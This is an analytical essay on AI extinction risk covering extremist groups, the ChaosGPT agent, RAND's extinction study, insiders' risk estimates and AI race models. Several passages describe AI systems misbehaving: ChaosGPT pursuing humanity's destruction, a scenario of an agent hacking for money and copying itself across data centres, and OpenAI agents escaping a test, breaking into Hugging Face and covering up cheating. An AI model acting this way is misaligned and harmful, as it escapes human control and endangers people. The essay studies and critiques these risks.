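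Ecological extremists disagree about how much of humanity should be eliminated. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto calls humanity a cancer and wants it gone from the planet. A group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted industrial civilisation to collapse, and would have accepted the deaths that followed. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also thinks the planet would be better off without us, but it rejects violence and coercion and asks people to stop having children.

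People driven by rage or a private grievance may be the largest group who want to cause mass harm. Torres thinks that the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 would have pressed a button to kill everyone on Earth. That is a guess, since people who hate their school don't necessarily hate everyone else. Still, Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity.

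*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) separates what these people want from why they want it. They may want to kill a large part of the population, destroy civilisation, set off an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. Two people with the same ideology can have different aims, as the environmentalists show.

### Who would want a weapon nobody controls

An omnicidal actor and a successionist might both want humanity gone and might release the same system, but the successionist also wants something worthwhile to come after us. If the system killed everyone and broke down an hour later, the successionist would see that as a disaster. The omnicidal actor would have what he wanted, and an ecological extremist might be glad that the machines had stopped too.

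Ordinary criminals and states want to keep control of their weapons. An extortionist must be able to call off the attack, or his victims have no reason to pay. A general wants a weapon that stops when the enemy surrenders and never turns on his own side. Either might lose control of an AI system, but would consider that a failure.

Many omnicidal actors also have reasons to want control of an AI. A cult that expects its members to survive needs a weapon that spares them. Someone who wants to end suffering should worry that a freed AI would keep people alive in misery, or fill the galaxy with new minds that suffer. Kaczynski opposed advanced technology, so he probably would not have trusted an AI to abolish it. An uncontrolled AI best suits someone who doesn't care what happens afterwards, which fits people driven by rage better than people driven by any of these ideologies. But people who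 want to end the world may not think this carefully.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and scientific training than most groups that have wanted an apocalypse. Shoko Asahara founded it as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He taught at first that his followers could avert the end of the world, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

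By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan. It recruited scientists, and its followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen in CTC Sentinel (2026). Aum bought land in Australia to look for uranium, and several members visited Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines.

The cult's biological weapons programme failed. Members brewed large quantities of what they hoped were deadly substances and sprayed them in and around Tokyo, but apparently no one fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the supposed poison and nearly drowned, but was otherwise unharmed. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

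Aum had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The attack fell far short of the world war that Asahara had hoped to start.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs these efforts from interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the long project. Philipp Bleek, who worked on its early stages, concludes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that biological attacks are harder than people often suppose. Several things went wrong for Aum, and fixing any one of them probably wouldn't have been enough for it to succeed. For example, the head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked practical knowledge of working with bacteria.

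Bleek also thinks that Aum's incompetence contributed about as much to its failures as the difficulty of the task. The cult moved from one project to another and gave little attention to technical problems. A later group might be more competent. Aum's leaders also kept trying for years despite repeated failures, and killed people as soon as they found a method that worked.

The Islamic State also had large resources. At its height it had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet Bergen reports that it never built an effective programme for weapons of mass destruction. Both cases are evidence that money and people are not enough, but they are weaker evidence about extinction, since neither group was trying to kill everyone.

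### ChaosGPT and the unleashed agent

In April 2023, an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an AI agent based on a free program that let OpenAI's language models plan and carry out tasks without waiting for a person's approval. Its assigned goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. It searched the web for information about powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused. It achieved none of its goals. The user published videos of it, so it may have been a stunt.

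Agents of that period tended to lose track of a plan after a few steps. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents could finish some research tasks that take a person hours, and agents being tested had carried out real break-ins. This is still a very long way from destroying humanity, but nobody can now assume that an agent with ChaosGPT's instructions would only post on social media.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat ChaosGPT as an early warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security. They argue that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent that has no safeguards and telling it to survive and spread. In their scenario, the agent steals money by hacking, as North Korean state hackers already do, copies itself to scattered data centres and uses the money to fund larger projects.

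If that happened, arresting the person who started the agent would not stop it. The instruction also needn't mention killing anybody, so someone could give it out of curiosity. But the agent would face the same obstacle as the self-sovereign agents, because existing models could not yet manage the whole process of copying themselves to rented computers.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating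 of the climate, and estimated whether each could kill even the last survivors.

Vermeer's team found nuclear war to be the least likely route to extinction. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. They took disease more seriously and could not rule it out. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, something would therefore have to hunt down communities that had isolated themselves. The climate case came closest to refuting the hypothesis, because industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers could not say what AI would add to such a plan.

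In all three cases, somebody or something has to be trying. The Sociable quotes RAND's finding that extinction was not plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and that even then the actor would face major constraints. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing
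- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it are gone

ChaosGPT had the first of the four properties, the objective, but none of the others. A person can supply the objective in one sentence, whereas the other three depend on how capable AI becomes and what people connect it to. RAND's result is therefore more reassuring about accidents than about people who want to kill everyone. The actor could also be an AI, since Vermeer accepts that someone could unintentionally build one with all four properties.

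The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone they conquer. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that took control by similar means could cause extinction later, in any way and at any speed it chose. The Observatory also objected that a very advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND's researchers chose.

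The second objection is right, and it limits what any study of this kind can prove. The comparison with Rotterdam is weaker, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. An AI would need some equivalent of that army before a show of force could make a country surrender to it. But the Observatory is right that loss of control could come long before extinction, and might be enough for someone who only wanted to bring down civilisation.

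### Whether AI could supply the missing competence

Omnicidal people are probably few and usually inept. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged the chance of terrorists causing harm on this scale "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". They stressed that a person could hardly do it alone. A plot would need several people, who would usually have to share the motive, and few ideologies could persuade a whole group to end the world.

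Capable AI threatens this protection most directly. If AI agents could do the work of a team, a man with a private grievance would no longer have to convince anyone to help him. He also wouldn't have to worry about his helpers having second thoughts. This had been a problem for Aum, whose members murdered a follower who wanted to leave.

Small changes in competence could also matter a great deal. Suppose that 100 people want to kill everyone and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.01 per cent. If AI raised each person's chance to one in a thousand, the total would be

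1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5 per cent,

which is about 950 times higher, with no increase in the number of people who want it. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the attempts are independent. If all 100 people relied on the same AI model and it failed them at the same step, their attempts would be little better than one.

There is some evidence that AI is already helping terrorists, but it is limited. Bergen cites interviews by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, who had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. He also cites the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which questioned 27 AI models about such weapons and judged that a third gave real assistance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman warned in June 2026 that some AI systems beat virologists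 with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. But Aum's virologist could presumably have answered many such questions too, and his programme failed partly for lack of practical skill. An AI that can help a beginner correct his mistakes as he works would therefore be a bigger change than one that only answers such questions well.

Terrorists also tend to prefer what already works. The man who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 killed 49 people with guns. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, although the FBI held a leading government weapons researcher responsible for them. Bergen uses the comparison to show how much easier simple methods are. But it is weak evidence of what an expert could do if he wanted to kill as many people as possible, because someone who mails letters to journalists and politicians probably has particular victims in mind.

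Bergen thinks the danger is more credible this time because the warnings come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. This is a poor reason, since those leaders have an interest in making their products sound powerful. Exaggerating a threat can also do harm. False fears about Saddam Hussein's weapons helped lead the United States into war in Iraq in 2003, and Bergen says about 200,000 Iraqi civilians died in the invasion and civil war.

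The record of failure is strong evidence about people who had to do the work themselves, but much weaker evidence about people with AI agents that could do most of it for them. Nobody has yet shown how much difference these agents would make. Some plots might not need much competence. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a terrorist could sabotage the safeguards around a dangerous technology, including a superintelligent AI, without being able to build one, though they think this would lead to catastrophe only in unusual circumstances.

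AI could also make plots harder to notice. Aum's neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. One person working with AI agents might do nothing that neighbours would notice, although if he used a company's AI system, he would leave a record that the company could check.

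## People who know the risk and go ahead

Some staff at the large AI companies think their work has a serious chance of killing everybody, and they continue anyway. They don't want to hurt anyone, but they have the skill that most people who have wanted to end the world lacked. They usually defend their work by pointing to how good the future will be if AI goes well, or by arguing that somebody worse will build it if they don't.

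### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives express more fear in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees are generally the most concerned.

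Leaders in the field have given similar numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who no longer works for an AI company, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction.

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Things could go really badly without humanity dying out, and only Hubinger's figure has a deadline. Nobody calculated the estimates from data, and people inside a laboratory can say "10 per cent" to express enormous uncertainty. But the danger would still matter even if the estimates were far too high. If the true chance were a tenth of Hubinger's minimum, the expected death toll would still be 80 million.

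Hubinger worries about future systems that can improve themselves. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he called the risk from existing models "low". The one-in-ten gamble with everyone's life that he described comes from continuing towards superintelligence without a plan for controlling it, not from each new release.

Critics suspect that such warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. This theory fits Coxon poorly. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still has equity in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise its value. Business Today also reports that investors sold shares after the heads of the companies called for a slowdown. Critics also suspect that the companies want regulation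 that only large incumbents could afford to meet, which is harder to rule out.

The companies have mostly kept building. According to the Cyprus Mail, OpenAI launched its model Astra on 3 September, moments after admitting that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems. The newspaper quotes a milder statement from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable. The concern did not delay the release. The newspaper also gives a reason that executives seldom give themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public at valuations well above $1 trillion.

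### A gamble on a longer life

Sam Altman once described the good outcome as "so unbelievably good" that anyone who talks about it sounds crazy, and the bad one as "lights out for all of us". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes both remarks and concludes from his writing about people merging with machines that he wants humanity to go extinct. That is a critic's interpretation, and someone who thinks the potential benefits justify the risk could have made the same remarks.

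In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk the benefits of superintelligence could justify, and argues that even high risks are often worth accepting. This surprised many people whom his earlier writing had persuaded to take the dangers seriously. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die each day.

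Take someone with 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and she lives for another 1,000 years, and if it goes badly, she dies at once. With a risk of death of x, launching it gives her (1 − x) × 1,000 expected years. That is more than 40 as long as x is below

1 − 40/1,000 = 96 per cent.

Instead of 1,000 years, Bostrom uses 1,400, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever. His break-even risk is 97 per cent. It is that high almost entirely because of the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to her life, the break-even risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

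But she doesn't have to choose between now and never. Suppose that ten more years of safety work would cut the risk from 50 to 20 per cent, and that she has a 10 per cent chance of dying before then. Launching now gives her 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 expected years. Waiting gives her

0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 720,

even without counting the ten years she spends waiting. On the same count, she should prefer an immediate launch only if her chance of dying during the delay is above 37.5 per cent. A healthy student would therefore want to wait and a frail 90-year-old would not. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way, and argues that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier date.

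In his general version, everyone faces the same yearly chance of dying, m₀ = 1/40, which falls to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate r. Setting the derivative of expected life-years to zero gives the best launch date, and rearranging his formula gives the risk that people should accept on that date:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, they should launch once the risk has fallen to 32 per cent. If it removes 20 per cent a year, they should wait until the risk has fallen to about 10 per cent. The starting risk isn't in the formula, so it affects how long people wait but not how much risk they accept, unless it is already below the threshold and they launch at once.

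People following the formula would respond to a major safety discovery by launching sooner, at the same risk. With 5 per cent progress a year and a starting risk of 50 per cent, their best wait is almost nine years, by which time the risk is 32 per cent. If a discovery cut the starting risk to 40 per cent, they would launch after four and a half years, again at 32 per cent. Binder (2021) similarly worried in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish actors will accept very risky gambles.

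Bostrom's death rate also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. A one-in-forty chance of dying each year fits the average number of years people have left, but most of those deaths are decades away. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the world's eight billion people rather than 2.5 per cent. At the 32 per cent mark, another year of work would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1.6 percentage points, about twice the share of people who would die while waiting. So someone who accepts the rest of the model should still wait longer than it implies.

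Bostrom also argues that people should usually launch later if they care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life count for less, or if they dislike large gambles. They should launch earlier if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. He expects safety work to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it. Insofar as he gives practical advice, it is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

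That plan works only if the finished system stays contained while people study it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and neither company noticed at first. If a much more capable system could do the same, the danger would come before the pause.

### Other people's lives

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. If humanity survives for even a few thousand more years, the great majority of people who will ever live have not been born, and extinction would prevent all of their lives. Binder considered the gamble for humanity as a whole and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be worth taking. That risk is far below 97 per cent but still higher than most people would expect.

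In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the share of the population that a launch would be expected to kill. So a gamble with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone scores the same as a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Almost anyone would call that plan monstrous, but it would at least leave survivors who could have children and rebuild. That gives anyone who cares about future generations a reason to think the gamble is worse, though someone might defend the gamble by saying that running a risk isn't the same as killing people and that everybody faces the same odds.

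A surgeon needs the patient's consent, even when the operation is clearly a good idea. The mathematician Haggstrom complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that it is reasonable to require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He expects that most people, if asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, would think the question was mad. Haggstrom cites no survey, but he is probably right that few would accept a risk anywhere near 97 per cent.

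A dying patient could object that the healthy majority would be voting to let her die. That is a real harm, and people who want to slow down should admit it. But nobody can launch a superintelligence for one patient, so granting her request would affect everyone. An executive's wish for a longer life doesn't settle who may make that decision.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that it is correct to count only existing people, or that he endorses doing so all things considered. Haggstrom finds these caveats too convenient, because readers in powerful positions may remember the conclusion and forget the conditions. The argument has reached such people. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter in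 February (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*), though that doesn't show that he agreed with it.

### How a race makes everyone less careful

Someone who isn't swayed by the prize can still go ahead because of the competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster for everyone.

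Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leading team's ability is 0.3 higher than the runner-up's, both know it, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by going just below 0.2, and would do so because it prefers a 20 per cent chance of success to a loss it counts as worthless. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.3, where the runner-up can't overtake it even with a safety level of zero. The leader wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, losing would matter less to the runner-up, and the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the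 enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The most able team would still have won if every team had taken full precautions, so cutting corners only makes its AI more dangerous.

The formulas also show how the danger depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table gives the chance of disaster when dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible ability to the highest.

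| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them each make disaster more likely here. So does information about rivals' progress, because a team that learns a rival is right behind it has a reason to drop nearly all its precautions. AI companies publish test results with almost every new model, so their situation is closest to the bottom row.

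Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. When ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom beats four others. If the possible gap in ability is six times as large as in the table and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

People in real races may not behave like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices gave a larger immediate reward but raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be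 more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people who dislike risk would play more safely. In their data on 338 people, the researchers then found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

Those later findings fit the idea that fear of losing drives people to take risks, but the researchers looked for them only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of being behind was statistically weak in some analyses. Also, an unsafe player in the game endangered only himself, whereas the danger to other people is what matters most in AI.

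*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) concentrates on that missing feature. A company that speeds up keeps the advantage of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger. In Gan's main example, three racing companies get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from someone else's scenario and adjusted the model so that racing companies would choose that speed. The example therefore shows only how much competition could matter.

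### Better us than them

People who join a race despite knowing the risk often say they are more careful than their competitors, so the world is safer if they win. Anthropic is the obvious test of this claim because observers have traditionally considered it more cautious than its rivals.

The argument is partly right. A careful leader with a long lead can stop and do extra safety work without losing. Bostrom calls this "burning lead" and considers it one of the better kinds of pause, because it needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But early in 2026 he judged that nobody could tell who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. In the race model, safety depends on the size of the lead. A team with a tiny lead takes hardly any precautions, even if it has good intentions, unless it is willing to risk losing.

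A team could be willing to lose rather than lower its safety further. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider this case, but the outcome follows from their rules. Suppose the leader in the earlier example refuses to let its safety fall below 0.8. The runner-up can now win at a safety level just under 0.5, and has no reason to go lower unless a third team is close behind. The careful team loses, but its restraint reduces the chance of disaster from 70 to about 50 per cent. Gan similarly finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less. This does much less good than a common rule, and it depends on how the companies would divide the prize.

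Joining a race in order to win it safely is harder to defend, because the new team makes the others less careful. With enmity 1 and no information, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and three teams run 67 per cent. Suppose the third team would itself take only a 20 per cent risk. If it won a third of the time, the overall risk would be

2/3 × 67% + 1/3 × 20% ≈ 51%,

slightly worse than if it had never entered. Its precautions would also slow it down, so it would probably win less often than that. If it won a fifth of the time, the risk would be about 57 per cent.

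These calculations leave out other ways a careful company can help. It can publish safety research that its rivals copy, and governments may listen to it because it builds the technology it is warning about. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of several rivals supported him. They might not have supported a professor who made the same call. How much good their support does depends on whether anyone slows down.

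The evidence from inside Anthropic is mixed. Coxon told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to lead to this eventually, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. This paranoia corresponds to what the race model calls enmity. If a company exaggerates how bad its rival's victory would be, it will take risks that a more accurate view would not justify. Staff at every company can also tell themselves that they are the responsible ones, though at most one company can be the most careful.

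Countries make the same argument. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", but he has also called the alarm a hoax, so by his own account he isn't knowingly taking a risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who do believe the warnings might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This would make sense only if they thought the rival's victory was nearly as bad as the catastrophe. Building superintelligence first wouldn't protect them, because if either the US or China lost control of it, people in both countries could die.

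Self-interest doesn't always favour racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analysed two firms that would lose everything in a disaster. When the danger is moderate, either racing or holding back can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When the danger is high, only holding back is stable. A firm that believes the danger is very high therefore can't justify racing just by pointing to a competitor.

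### Judging the people who go ahead

On the scale of intent, most of these people are in the racer's position. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is a substantial risk, so whether they are reckless depends on whether they can justify taking it. The prize might justify gambling with one's own life, but not with the lives of billions of people who haven't agreed to it. The race is a better excuse, but only for someone who makes disaster less likely by taking part, and the models give little reason to assume that.

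The case for going ahead depends on how a person's own work changes the danger, not on the total danger. Hubinger puts the chance of disaster above 10 per cent, but he works on making AI safer, and his work may reduce that chance if other people would build superintelligence anyway. An executive who decides to train a more powerful model adds to the danger directly, so his decision is harder to justify. People whose safety work helps their company sell the next model fall in between.

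Many observers are harsh on everyone who knows the risk and goes ahead. The writer Cal Newport titled his response to Hubinger *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that the company doesn't yet know how to fix it, an admission whose frankness wouldn't persuade anyone to stay on the plane.

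Part of the anger at people who knowingly take this risk comes from the fact that they recognized the danger and went ahead anyway. Someone who sends traffic across a bridge he sincerely believes is sound has made a mistake if it collapses, but someone who suspected it was cracked has risked lives he had no right to risk. The builders of AI also stand to gain more than others. If AI goes well, they get wealth and fame on top of the benefits everyone else gets, while a catastrophe would kill people who were never offered a share.

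This is a fair reason to blame them more than someone who examined the evidence carefully and got it wrong, but it doesn't show that they are more dangerous. A builder who fears a disaster will probably run more tests and spend more on safeguards than one who dismisses the risk as science fiction, and he may support a law that would restrain everyone, including him.

Harsh judgement can also punish people for being candid. People knew how worried Hubinger was only because he told them, and an equally worried executive who kept quiet attracted no headlines. If people can ruin their careers by admitting to a 10 per cent risk but face no penalty for never estimating it, fewer will estimate it. An engineer who finds the blame hard to bear can resign, as Coxon did, but it is much easier to decide that the danger was always small.

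## People who judge the risk to be small

Many people judge the danger from AI to be small for reasons unrelated to easing their consciences. Their critics say they underestimate the danger, but nobody can know that without knowing how large it is. Nobody has measured the risk of losing control of AI, so the sceptics may turn out to be right.

People can be impressed by AI and still judge the risk to be small. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will do much of the work people do now but will neither wipe out humanity nor let one country overpower the rest. People who hold this view range from very optimistic to pessimistic.

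Most sceptical arguments support at least one of these beliefs:

- AI capable of taking control is a long way off.
- An AI system that could take control wouldn't try to.
- If one did try, people would notice and stop it in time.

People can judge the risk to be small even if they are unsure about every step that leads to it. A sceptic might give a 10 per cent chance that AI becomes capable of taking control this century, a 10 per cent chance that a capable system would try, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody would stop it. All three must happen for AI to take control, so the sceptic multiplies the chances and gets 0.1 per cent. Someone certain that any one of the three would not happen would put the risk at zero, while someone who put the chances at 90, 50 and 50 per cent would get 22.5 per cent. These inputs are invented, but real forecasters disagree by about as much.

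### Whether capable AI is a long way off

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. He has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. One reason is that he thinks language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence. They learn mostly from text and lack a good enough model of the physical world to predict what their actions will do.

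In talks in 2023, he put part of this case as a formula. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If each token has a probability e of sending the answer wrong, and the model never recovers, an answer n tokens long will be right with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing an error, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 5,000 tokens is right less than 1 per cent of the time.

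The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model never recovers from a mistake. Models do repair some of their mistakes. If a model repairs 99 of every 100, e falls to 0.001 per cent and the 5,000-token answer is right 95 per cent of the time. OpenAI's agents have recently improved at research tasks that take a person hours, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long answers are bound to fail.

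LeCun has since acknowledged some of this progress. At a press event in Seoul in October, according to the Korean news site iNews24, he said that today's AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those are large exceptions. AI researchers write software and hackers attack it, so a system that was good only at software could still speed up AI research and break into computers. At least one claim about mathematics calls for caution, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still unverified in late November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

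He may still be right that language models will stall. But his company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves, and he expects them to overtake language models. He finds it reassuring that AI lacks this ability now, but if AMI Labs succeeds, AI will have it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Somebody first has to turn a new method into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change to suit them. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because owners had to redesign their factories around it. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted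 for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

This argument doesn't depend on AI research slowing down. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says that people shouldn't start agreeing with it because a new model disappoints, or stop because of a breakthrough.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in the job market, but it offers much less protection against loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the break-in didn't depend on a business adopting them. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of concluding that AI is continuous with past technologies just because its effects arrive gradually. That is a little unfair, because they say in their guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate and that a reader can accept one without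 the other. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they also accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same is presumably true of an escaped AI system.

### Whether an AI system would try

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks the fear of AI comes from confusing machines with animals. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that evolution has not primed AI, unlike us, to fight for survival. He describes AI as code that people write, own and control, and thinks it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. LeCun likewise considers the urge to dominate a biological trait, not a consequence of intelligence, according to an article on the French site Developpez, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026).

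They are right that intelligence doesn't guarantee ambition. Many brilliant people have no wish to run anything. But a machine can behave as if it wanted something without being alive. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it protects the queen because losing it makes the game harder to win. An agent with a long task might similarly protect its access to computers because it can't finish the task without them. The toaster comparison fails because nobody gives a toaster a goal and lets it choose the steps.

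Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), an essay by two writers who claim no special expertise in AI, also finds little evidence that agents act of their own volition. But it accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. It lists what the agents did in the Hugging Face case, including violating instructions, hacking into outside databases and covering up cheating.

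LeCun explains the same case by saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have kept them off the internet. He means this to be reassuring, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks the agents were rebelling. But if he is right, the agents were following instructions when they attacked a company that nobody had intended them to attack, and people who fear misalignment worry about just that kind of obedience.

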